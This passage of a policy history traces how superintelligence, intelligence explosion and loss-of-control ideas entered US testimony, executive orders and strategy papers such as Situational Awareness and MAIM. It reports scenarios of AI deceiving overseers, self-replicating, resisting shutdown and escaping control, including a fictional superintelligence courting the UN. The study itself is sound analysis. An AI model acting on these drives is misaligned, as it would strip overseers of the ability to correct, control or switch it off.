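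The enemy behind these events is Mr. Diggs, the chief executive of an international technology company, rather than China. Hopkins reasoned that private companies were leading AI development and that the first superintelligence might well have a private owner. He called such a person a "super-individual" and compared the $44 billion that Musk had proposed to pay for Twitter with the annual output of countries. Diggs takes the advantage from the United States and wants to displace it by raising his organization to the status of a state. Hopkins noted that a government with the same ambition would pursue the same objectives: protect its own superintelligence, sabotage everyone else's, weaken the great powers and keep improving until the singularity.

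Hopkins described his method as a way to show that a scenario is concretely conceivable. The method normally includes a workshop of experts, but he worked alone, with comments on drafts from his thesis committee. He rated the scenario's danger to security at home as "extreme" and its dangers to deployed forces and American interests abroad as "major". These ratings describe how bad the consequences would be if the scenario occurred, and the table that presents them does not include its probability.

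Near the end, Hopkins described how the control assumption could fail. To improve as fast as possible, a superintelligence would want robots to run experiments and upgrade its hardware. Its owner would then have to decide whether to let it improve itself in a closed loop, without human help. If the assumption that it had no internal motivation proved false, it could break free at that point. In the last scene, Diggs introduces the system to the United Nations and leaves the stage. The system then tells the ambassadors that human leaders cannot be trusted and asks them to let it build a better future. The reader cannot tell whether it is still carrying out Diggs's wishes.

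Most of Hopkins's recommendations concern an enemy's use of AGI. He wanted research on how commanders could authenticate orders if an adversary could imitate any of them, and on what would happen if the country had to shut down its internet. He also suggested studying a joint international project on superintelligence, since rivals that worked together might be less inclined to attack one another out of fear. Most urgently, he proposed that governments regulate the use and sale of AGI before anyone builds it. Otherwise, he warned, a private company would decide what to teach the system, whom to sell it to, and how to verify that anyone could control it.

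## Testimony and presidential directives, 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and by the following spring senators were trying it themselves. Over the next two years, scientists and company executives testified to Congress about superhuman machines and loss of control. Little of that vocabulary appears in the presidential directives of the period, which refer instead to things an agency could count or test, such as the computing power used to train a model or its ability to copy itself.

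### Altman's hearing

On May 16, 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, along with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. According to the U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, read Altman his own statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare. The statement comes from a 2015 blog post in which Altman also recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a documented link to the AI risk literature.

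Altman replied that he expected better jobs in the future and that people should think of GPT-4, OpenAI's latest model, as "a tool, not a creature". Marcus said he did not think unemployment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would cause significant harm to the world, which he said could happen in many ways, but he did not describe a machine taking control.

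Altman was more specific about what he wanted from Congress. He suggested licensing and testing for models "above a threshold of capabilities", and pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent for global standards. When Senator Lindsey Graham proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licenses, Altman and Marcus agreed. Montgomery preferred to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies. Altman later gave an example of a dangerous capability that regulators could test for, a model's ability to copy itself and escape onto other computers. An agency could run that test without deciding whether superhuman machines threaten humanity.

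### Three accounts of losing control

The subcommittee met again on July 25 to hear Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei. All three had signed a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to the printed record of the hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal told them that the science-fiction image of a device "out of control, autonomous, self-replicating" was what caught his constituents' attention. He added that the witnesses' written statements reinforced such fears.

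Russell had briefed JASON in 2016 but did not persuade it. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, defined AGI as machines that match or exceed human capabilities in every relevant dimension. He took his warning from Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control. Russell called the usual route to this outcome the King Midas problem, in which a designer gives a machine a fixed goal that leaves out something people care about. A sufficiently intelligent machine may then acquire resources, prevent people from interfering and deceive them, because each step helps it reach the goal. A footnote refers the senators to Bostrom's book for such scenarios, so this link is also documented. But the King Midas problem does not require the machine to improve itself,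 and Russell's statement does not mention an intelligence explosion.

Russell admitted that nobody could yet write a safety rule that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence, or identify the earlier systems that might lead to them. He therefore proposed rules about behavior, which would require a maker to withdraw a system from the market if it copied itself, broke into other computers or helped terrorists build biological weapons. Providers would also need a proven way to shut down a system and all its copies, and would have to use it if the system began to replicate. He called these requirements necessary but not sufficient for safety. He also supported licensing, a new agency and an international coordinating body, and wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe, as makers of aircraft and medicines must.

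He doubted that more data and computing power alone would produce AGI. But he reminded the senators that in 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning.

Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, had won the Turing Award for his part in developing deep learning. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) used "superhuman AI" for systems that surpass human intelligence in most cognitive tasks, a lower threshold than Bostrom's for superintelligence. He expected human-level AI within a few years to a couple of decades. He argued that machines would probably overtake people once researchers understood the principles of human intelligence, because computers can pool what they learn and copy their programs.

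Bengio gave the most precise account of loss of control. He argued that an AI with a goal it can achieve only if it keeps running has a reason to prevent people from turning it off, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. His statement links to *The Basic AI Drives*, a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued that systems with almost any goal would tend to protect and improve themselves. Bengio took up the argument about self-protection but mentioned self-improvement only in a parenthesis, noting that an AI's algorithms might be "invented by the AI itself". He listed algorithms, computing power and data as the sources of an AI's "raw intellectual power", and suggested that governments monitor and possibly restrict all three.

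His requests to government were the most extensive of the three. They included licenses for people and companies with access to highly capable systems, registration of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and a treaty with a UN agency similar to the IAEA. He wanted ethics boards to review research that could rapidly advance AI capabilities, and a network of secure laboratories, under multilateral oversight, to develop defenses against rogue AI systems.

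Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, spent most of his statement on nearer dangers. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, offered a rough measure of how powerful an AI system is:

power = number of chips × speed of chips × efficiency of algorithms

Amodei estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithms were becoming twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of 5.7 to 20 times a year, or about 180 to 8,000 times in three years. A system's useful abilities may grow much more slowly. But these estimates explain how he could expect very rapid change without assuming that AI would improve itself, since people were still supplying what Bostrom calls "optimization power."

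Amodei expected that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. He thought the threat to humanity as a whole was further off and at least potentially real, but wrote that its "abstract and distant nature" made it hard to approach through policy. He therefore recommended working on more imminent risks as practice. The safety tests he proposed could address both kinds of risk, because they could also measure the capacity of autonomous systems to "escape control". A nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, was already trying to develop such tests. He suggested putting the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which specializes in measurement, in charge.

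He asked Congress to secure the chip supply, protect trained models from theft, require tests during training and before release, and fund research on how to test. He accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially. But he also wanted the United States to keep its lead, and argued that giving up the technology would hand its power to adversaries. His statement covered the risks of humanity losing control of AI and of a country losing its advantage to a rival. Bengio and Russell wrote mainly about loss of control.

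### The order of October 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, two days before a British summit on AI safety. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (Executive Office of the President, 2023) defines 33 terms, but not AGI, superintelligence or self-improvement. The order called the most worrying systems "dual-use foundation models". To qualify, a model had to be trained on broad data, generally without human labels, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and be applicable in many contexts. It also had to perform very well, or be easy to modify to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

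The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software weaknesses automatically; and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". A model met the definition even if its maker had added safeguards against these uses.

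The clause on evading control brought a narrower version of Vinge, Russell and Bengio's concern into a presidential directive. It covered deception, but not a system that openly refuses to shut down or one that people depend on too heavily to switch off. The word "permitting" also left unclear who evades control. An AI might deceive its operators in pursuit of its own goal, or a person might use an AI to deceive a regulator. The three tasks were only examples, so an official could have read the definition more broadly, but the order gave no further guidance on loss of control.

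Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defense. He told the secretary of commerce to require reports from companies that were developing these models or intended to. The companies had to describe their training plans, their security and who held the finished models, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Until NIST issued guidance, those results were to include any tests of "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". The order did not require companies to get a license, build an off switch or withdraw a model that failed testing.

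Officials cannot know how a model will perform before its maker trains it, so the order set temporary thresholds in computing power.

| What a company had to report | Threshold |
|---|---|
| A general model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster in one data center | A maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second |

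A cluster that just met the threshold would need 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days at full capacity, to reach the limit for a general model. Outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute are roughly a fifth of that limit, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models.

This kind of threshold is easy to apply because a company knows how much computing power it has used, but it becomes outdated as algorithms improve. If efficiency doubles each year, as Amodei estimated, after three years a developer could match a 10^26-operation model with an eighth as much computing power and stay well below the threshold. Self-improvement in Yudkowsky's strict sense, where an AI rewrites its own algorithms, would make the threshold obsolete even faster. The order partly allowed for this by requiring the secretary of commerce to update the technical conditions regularly.

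The order does not cite the July testimony, and the similarities between them do not prove that one led to the other. Four days before the hearing, the White House had announced seven AI companies' voluntary commitments, which already mentioned models that copy themselves. The companies, the witnesses and the White House were probably drawing on the same early work on safety testing. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

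### A contractor's warning

*An Action Plan to Increase the Safety and Security of Advanced AI*, published in March 2024, contains the strongest language of any government-funded document of this period. The State Department commissioned the study in late 2022 from Gladstone AI, a small company that briefed officials on AI. According to a TIME article that OODA Loop reposted in part, the plan's three authors spoke with more than 200 government employees, experts and workers at leading AI companies. They warned that in the worst case AI could pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species". They also wrote that advanced AI and AGI could "destabilize global security in ways reminiscent of the introduction of nuclear weapons".

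Others had already used nuclear history to make different points. Altman and Bengio cited the IAEA as a model for an international institution, and Russell told the story of Rutherford and Szilard to show that experts can be wrong about what is impossible. Gladstone's comparison is about the balance of power between states. The study covered both a race for AI weapons and a loss of control over AI, but the comparison fits the race better, because a nuclear bomb cannot resist the people who own it.

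Gladstone recommended that Congress make it a crime to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. A new federal agency would set the limit, perhaps just above the level used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Biden's order, by contrast, allowed a company to exceed its threshold as long as the company reported doing so.

The study presents the contractor's views and, according to a note at the front, does not reflect those of the State Department or the US government. By commissioning it, officials showed that they wanted advice on the subject, but not that they agreed with the advice. The department did not adopt the proposed limit. Gladstone published another report in 2025, about a possible national project to build superintelligence.

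### The Senate asks for a definition

On December 6, 2023, senators held a closed forum titled "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Russell (2023) told them in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* that his remarks drew in part on his July testimony. Bengio (2023) began his contribution, *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, with the acceleration of AI progress since 2019, when the most advanced model could not reliably count to ten.

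The forum was one of nine that Senators Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young organized before publishing a policy roadmap in May 2024. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes the roadmap's passage on AGI. The senators acknowledged a lack of widespread agreement on what AGI means and on when a developer would officially have achieved it. They encouraged the relevant committees to define it better with the help of experts, to assess "both the likelihood of AGI development and the magnitude of the risks", and to develop a policy framework based on the results.

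The request was modest, but it departed from the 2016 White House report, which had set such concerns aside. The four senators asked committees to determine whether the concerns justified a separate policy. Russell and Bengio's link to the forum is documented, and the forum's link to this passage is likely. The passage doesn't mention a country gaining an advantage or a machine escaping control, because the senators left it to the committees to define the risk.

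Wasil and Durgin collected public statements from American and Chinese officials and experts, and concluded that people in both countries worried about AGI, intelligence explosions and systems that escape control. Their American quotations include Bengio on loss of control, Amodei on existential risk and a senators' framework on AI-assisted weapons, but none mentions an intelligence explosion. The quotation that does comes from scientists at Peking University. Wasil and Durgin acknowledge that their selection was not systematic, so this difference may be an accident. But it matches the Senate testimony, in which witnesses discussed what AI might lead to but hardly mentioned runaway self-improvement as a cause.

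### Sullivan's range of futures

On October 24, 2024, Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on AI. The same day, his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, presented it to military officers and other students at the National Defense University in Washington. Sullivan told them that AI differed from earlier technologies in its speed, the uncertainty about its future and the leading role of private companies. Governments had played an early part in developing nuclear physics, space flight and the internet, but companies had driven most of the past decade's progress in AI.

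Sullivan reported that experts disagreed widely about what would happen next. Some expected AI capabilities to keep growing exponentially, "building on themselves to unlock paths we didn't know existed", perhaps well within the decade. Others thought progress had already leveled off or would soon slow considerably, in which case applying existing capabilities would matter most. Sullivan did not choose between these views, and he considered it his job to prepare the government for the full range of possibilities.

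Sullivan came closest to Good's argument with the phrase "building on themselves." It could mean that AI systems design better AI systems, or only that one advance makes the next one possible, as in most technologies. Sullivan cited no source for the phrase beyond his conversations with scientists, company leaders and others, so a link to the older literature is possible but not documented.

Preparing for the whole range resembles the approach in the 2016 White House report, which favored measures that would be useful whether or not superintelligence arrived. Many of the measures Sullivan described fit that approach. The memorandum called for secure chip supplies, more electricity for data centers, faster visas for AI experts and more intelligence work against the theft of AI technology. All of these would help the United States if AI progress slowed, and most would matter more if it accelerated.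 But they would also speed up AI development, which is a drawback if the pessimists about controlling AI are right.

In the speech, Sullivan described an American advantage that rivals threaten. He warned that the country could have the best models and still lose if competitors put theirs to military use sooner. This advantage is a lead in the ordinary military sense, which a country can lose through slow procurement. It has little to do with Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, which would allow its holder to dominate the world.

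The memorandum itself came closer to describing recursive self-improvement. It directed the AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, to seek voluntary tests of at least two of the most advanced models before release. The tests were to assess whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, carry out malicious behavior on its own, or "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities".

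### From self-improvement to automated model development

Good wrote about machines that design better machines. The memorandum similarly refers to models that automate the development of other models, but it does not specify that the new model must be better than the old one or that the process must continue. Its purpose is also different. The phrase "with such capabilities" refers back to cyberattacks, weapons and malicious behavior, so the immediate worry is that one dangerous model could produce others like it.

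| Earlier idea | Official counterpart | What an agency can check | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that design better machines (Good) | Automated development of other models (memorandum, 2024) | How much of the work a model can do without help | Whether each improvement makes the next one easier |
| A captive mind that talks its way out (Vinge) | Evasion of human control through deception (order, 2023) | Whether a model deceives its testers | The claim that a much greater intelligence would surely escape |
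| An intellect far beyond any human (Bostrom) | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations (order, 2023) | The number of operations | Any comparison with human ability |

The official versions gave agencies something to measure. A laboratory can give a model a set of AI research tasks, such as writing training code or running an experiment, and record how many it completes. Another laboratory can repeat the test, and officials can compare the results from year to year. People with different views on the intelligence explosion can still agree on how a model scored. This made the subject manageable for an institution like NIST, which would have struggled to test whether humanity was about to lose control of its future.

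The claim of runaway growth disappeared in the process. In terms of Bostrom's model, a test of automated model development gives a rough idea of how much of the optimization power the system itself supplies, and so of how near crossover might be. But the shape of growth after crossover depends on how recalcitrance changes as systems improve, and the test neither measures recalcitrance nor shows how it will change. A model that could do half the work of building its successor might therefore lead to either end of Sullivan's range with the same test score.

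Timing is another difficulty. The memorandum provided for tests before public release, which is the right time to stop a model from helping a terrorist. But a company that wants AI to speed up its own research can use a model internally months earlier, before the public and perhaps the government have seen it. Amodei had recommended tests at regular checkpoints during training, which would narrow this gap, but the memorandum's tests were voluntary and depended on what the companies chose to share.

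## Decisive advantage becomes a goal of states, 2024 and 2025

In Bostrom's account, an AI system or the project that built it might gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. In 2024 and 2025, a congressional commission and several American writers said that the United States should win a similar advantage before China did, or that each country should stop the other from winning one. They combined the old military idea of a lead that settles a rivalry with Good's explanation of how machines might produce such a lead.

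### What soldiers meant by "decisive"

The American armed forces had long used "decisive" for smaller achievements. In the National Military Strategy of January 1992, General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called for "decisive force", meaning enough strength to overwhelm an opponent and end a war quickly with few casualties. *Joint Vision 2010*, issued by his successor in 1996, used the full phrase, promising American forces a "decisive advantage" through control of the breadth, depth and height of the battlespace. The Army's operations manual of 2001 defined a decisive point as a place, event or system that gives a commander a marked advantage over an enemy. All three documents concern a battle or a campaign, and a commander would have to win such an advantage again in the next war.

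The Third Offset Strategy, which Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel launched in November 2014, extended the time scale from a campaign to a long rivalry with Russia and China. But the leads gained through earlier offsets were temporary. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, the Soviet Union had roughly matched the American arsenal by the 1970s, and rivals later acquired precision weapons too. Nobody expected a lead in stealth or guided bombs to widen by itself. The AI literature added that possibility, because a system that improves itself could keep extending its lead.

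### Aschenbrenner's chain of steps

On June 4, 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay about the coming decade. He had previously worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. Axios' summary for general readers, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), cautioned that he had roots in effective altruism, a movement long worried about AI, and invested in AI companies.

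Aschenbrenner linked his argument to the older literature by opening his chapter on the intelligence explosion, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, with Good's 1965 paragraph. He described his own scenario as recursive self-improvement with "no sci-fi required". He ended the quotation just before Good's condition that the machine be docile, though he discussed the control problem at length elsewhere in the essay.

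In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the first step was to automate only AI research. AI researchers read papers, think of experiments, run them on a computer and interpret the results, so automating their work doesn't require a robot that can cope with the physical world, as automating plumbing would. He expected AI to match the best human researchers by the end of 2027. He estimated that companies would by then have enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, and soon afterward to run them at 10 to 100 times human speed.

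The second step was the explosion itself, in which he thought the automated researchers could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He estimated that better algorithms had been making AI training about three times as efficient each year, which compounds to a factor of about 100,000 in a decade. He had already discounted heavily for obstacles, since he assumed that roughly a million times as much research effort would speed up progress only tenfold.

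The main obstacle is computing power for experiments, since a million times as many researchers would have to share the same chips. Aschenbrenner replied that the machines would choose experiments better, make fewer programming errors and learn more from small trials. He observed that some human researchers already achieve ten times as much as others with the same resources. He credited the best version of the objection to his friend James Bradbury, who asked why tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to the leading models and answered that they lack chips. Aschenbrenner thought they also worked on the wrong problems and did not know what the companies had learned.

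Another obstacle is that ideas become harder to find. Aschenbrenner modeled this as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, which is equivalent to

progress = (cumulative research effort)^r

If AI supplies all the research effort and each gain in efficiency lets the same chips run proportionally more researchers, progress accelerates explosively when r is above 1, grows exponentially when r equals 1, and grows more slowly than exponentially when r is below 1. Aschenbrenner estimated that algorithms had improved about 100-fold in four years while the effective research staff of a leading laboratory had grown perhaps tenfold. Since 100 = 10^2, these estimates give r = 2, well above the threshold for explosive acceleration.

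His estimate credits the researchers with all of the progress, although he treats computing power for experiments as a separate input and laboratories acquired far more of it over the same years. If the extra chips accounted for a factor of ten in the 100-fold gain, r falls to 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies an economic model to the same question and argues that progress through software alone could be especially fast because nobody would have to build new factories first. The disagreement is therefore about a number that economists can try to estimate, but the available data barely separate the effects of people and chips.

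Aschenbrenner also offered a slower schedule, in which partly automated research runs 1.5 to 2 times as fast as before in 2026 or 2027, more than 3 times as fast a year later, and more than 10 times as fast by 2028 or 2029. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that the claim of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. If AGI arrived later, everything that follows from it would be delayed, but this would not by itself refute the argument about feedback.

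### From superintelligence to military dominance

Aschenbrenner's third step was to argue that a lead in research would become a military lead. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicted that superintelligence would confer a "decisive military advantage". His example was the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated Iraq's large army in a 100-hour ground campaign. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, which implies that military technology would advance about 7 to 30 times as fast as usual.

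The political scientist Stephen Biddle had argued in 1996 that technology alone did not explain the outcome of the Gulf War. He found that Iraqi units had prepared their positions badly and posted too few sentries, and that the coalition's weapons were so deadly partly because its crews were skilled enough to exploit such errors. The coalition had also spent years manufacturing those weapons and learning to use them. Aschenbrenner expected robot factories to shorten the manufacturing time, but he gave less attention to the time needed to learn to use new weapons.

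Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner anticipated this objection and argued that a leader could destroy a rival's deterrent in advance by finding its submarines with better sensors, sabotaging its missiles with tiny drones and shooting down whatever remained. Such an attack would have to be extremely reliable. If an attacker has a 99 percent chance of disabling each of 100 launchers, and the chances are independent, the probability of disabling all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. This calculation would not apply to a method that disabled every launcher at once, such as corrupting a shared command network, and he mentioned that a leader might deactivate all of a rival's weapons remotely. Hopkins had needed much the same assumption in his 2022 thesis.

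Aschenbrenner cited Cortés in Mexico, Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean as examples of small groups that won enormous power with a modest technological edge and greater cunning. He probably drew on a 2020 blog post in which Kokotajlo used the same unusual trio as precedents for a takeover by AI. In Kokotajlo's post the conquerors stood for an AI, whereas Aschenbrenner used them to show what "whoever controls superintelligence" could do.

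In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner argued that a chief executive with a private superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government. He concluded that the decisive advantage should belong to a state, under an established chain of command. He predicted that some kind of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028, and expected the leading laboratories to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He did not expect outright nationalization, and suggested that the arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

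Aschenbrenner also argued for a lead on safety grounds. A two-year lead, he reasoned, would let the United States pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure its systems were under control, while a two-month lead would not. He doubted that a treaty would provide the same opportunity. Nuclear arms control worked in the 1980s because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so a little cheating gained neither side much. If a few months of secret work on AI could bring permanent dominance, the temptation to cheat would be overwhelming. This argument against treaties depends on a fast takeoff, because in a slow one a few months of cheating would gain less and inspectors would have longer to discover it.

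He proposed to offer China a deal once the United States was clearly going to win, with guarantees of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits. But in a footnote he recognized that everyone would have a strong incentive to disable an enemy's computing clusters before the leader's advantage became permanent. China would therefore receive the offer at about the time it had the most reason to attack.

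### The Commission's Manhattan Project

Five months after the essay appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to advise it on China, published its annual report. The first recommendation in its technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-center companies, and it wanted the secretary of defense to assign a "DX" rating to items that AI depends on, so that suppliers would have to fill orders for them before all others.

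The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. An AI that only equaled people would meet the first description, but the second requires one that beats the best of them at everything, which is close to Bostrom's superintelligence. A program with this goal could therefore be judged a success at two very different points. The recommendation names the United States as the intended leader and does not mention self-improvement or loss of control.

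The recommendation also has no footnote. The chapter draws on a hearing of February 1, 2024, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), held four months before Aschenbrenner published his essay, so the witnesses could not have been repeating it. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, claimed the idea. In an interview for Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), he recalled proposing it to his colleagues and explained that the Manhattan and Apollo projects had worked through contracts with industry. Aschenbrenner had imagined a similar arrangement, but people had compared AI with the Manhattan Project for years. The essay and the recommendation may be linked, but neither the recommendation nor the interview documents a connection.

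The interviewer asked Kuiken about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI. He acknowledged risks along the way, but mainly answered that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. That preference does not address whether either government could control AGI.

The evidence in the chapter supports a broad technological rivalry more than a race to AGI. The Commission found the United States ahead in advanced chips, computing power and AI models, and cited an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. It also described Chinese plans to apply AI widely, including the "AI+" initiative, which aims to combine digital technology with the rest of the economy, and military uses such as unmanned vehicles. China could also pursue AGI, and Kuiken argued that Americans should expect to be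 surprised by its progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model, which made that warning more persuasive but also suggested that an American lead might be short.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most elaborate answer to the Commission was *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published in March 2025. The paper agreed that AI might give one state overwhelming power, but argued that an attempt to obtain it would provoke sabotage or war. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the one-sentence statement on extinction that Russell, Bengio and Amodei signed. Eric Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts.

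The paper distinguishes two kinds of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state defeat its adversaries in most circumstances without canceling their nuclear deterrents, perhaps through a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would cancel the deterrents too and leave rivals at the holder's mercy. Strategic monopoly is nearly Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, with a state as the usual holder, while subnuclear dominance is closer to what soldiers meant by "decisive".

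Hendrycks and colleagues credited Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion but replaced the term "recursive self-improvement" with "intelligence recursion". They imagined many AIs designing the next generation together without human help, whereas Yudkowsky had imagined one AI rewriting its own mind. In their example, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each work 100 times as fast as a person, which is equivalent to a million people. They assumed, as Aschenbrenner had, that this might make research only ten times as fast, which would still fit ten years of progress into one.

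A recursion endangers everyone if the state that starts it loses control, and if that state keeps control and obtains superintelligence, its rivals' survival depends on its goodwill. A rival therefore has a reason to stop the project whether or not it expects the AI to obey. This argument, the paper's best contribution, reunites the fear of losing control of AI with the fear of a rival that controls it. Hopkins had separated the two by assuming control. The three authors considered loss of control the likely result of a full-speed recursion with existing safeguards. They also feared that leaders might accept a risk above 10 percent rather than lose a race. For comparison, they recalled that the physicist Arthur Compton had set a limit of three in a million on the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

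From this they derived Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, modeled on the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, each state refrains from seeking a monopoly because it expects others to disable its project first. A rival would begin with espionage, then turn to covert sabotage, such as bribing an employee to corrupt the training data. If that failed, it could openly attack a data center's cooling or power supply with cyberweapons, then bomb the site, and finally threaten unrelated targets. In their view, building underground would offer little protection because it would take three to five times as long, cost hundreds of billions of dollars and still leave the project open to hackers and disloyal staff.

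Hendrycks and colleagues considered the Commission's plan a provocation because satellites could easily spot such a project, China would not wait passively for it to succeed, and many of the best researchers it would need are Chinese nationals. But they criticized a more extreme plan than the Commission had published. They described a desert compound that would build superintelligence to secure a monopoly on power, whereas the Commission recommended contracts with companies for "U.S. AGI leadership". Their point about provocation may still hold, since Chinese planners could read the recommendation's language about "racing to and acquiring" AGI as a bid for dominance.

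### Detection, thresholds and escalation

A threat of sabotage can deter a rival only if states can see which projects to target. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in a 2025 article that states would struggle to observe each other's progress toward superintelligence, and might either miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that laboratories are easy to penetrate, and that a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or an office messaging program would be enough to spy on most AI companies. It adds that inspections could supplement espionage. AI inspectors, it suggests, might one day check a data center's work on site and report only whether it complied, without revealing secrets.

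Large data centers are hard to hide, but satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or redesigning the model. That information would have to come from human sources and hacked messages. *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for companies to protect their models from terrorists and small hostile states. Their security would then have to keep out North Korea but still let China in, which would be hard to achieve.

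Even with perfect information, a state would need to know when to act. The forecaster Peter Wildeford argued in March 2025 that nuclear deterrence had an unmistakable trigger, the launch of a weapon, while AI improves gradually and has no equivalent. The nearest thing to a threshold in the paper is the start of fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from today's AI-assisted research. This is a better line than "superintelligence", because a state could act on it before the dangerous system existed. But a company might automate 50, 90 and then 99 percent of its research without announcing it. Aschenbrenner expected research to be three times as fast before the last human bottlenecks disappeared. Later in 2025, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja responded to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a title that implies the alternatives are worse, even though the scheme may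 be imperfect.

Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, criticized the analogy with mutual assured destruction soon after the paper appeared. Under MAIM, a state threatens to attack a research program rather than to retaliate after an attack, so the side that wants to preserve the balance strikes first. To reduce the danger of escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues had recommended that governments explain their likely responses in advance, put data centers far from cities and improve their cyberweapons so that they would not need bombs. They thought physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

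A simple model shows how reliable the sabotage would have to be. Let V be the value that a state places on completing its project, L its loss if a rival disables the project, and p the chance that this happens. A state that weighs only these outcomes will hold back if

p · L > (1 − p) · V, or p > V / (V + L)

If V and L are equal, a rival needs better than an even chance of success. If the state values superintelligence at nine times what it would lose by failing, p must exceed 90 percent. Deterrence is therefore hardest to maintain when leaders believe the most ambitious claims about what superintelligence would give them. Fear of losing control makes deterrence easier, because it lowers the value of completing the project.

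Past efforts to stop rivals' nuclear programs have a mixed record. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites American plans in the early 1960s to cripple China's program as evidence that leaders consider preventive attacks, but the United States did not carry out those plans, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's centrifuges without ending its program. Sabotage might delay a rival by months or years, and *Superintelligence Strategy* does not forecast a standoff lasting decades. The hope was that fear of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspections and then develop more capable AI under agreed conditions.

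### Wonder weapons and penetrated laboratories

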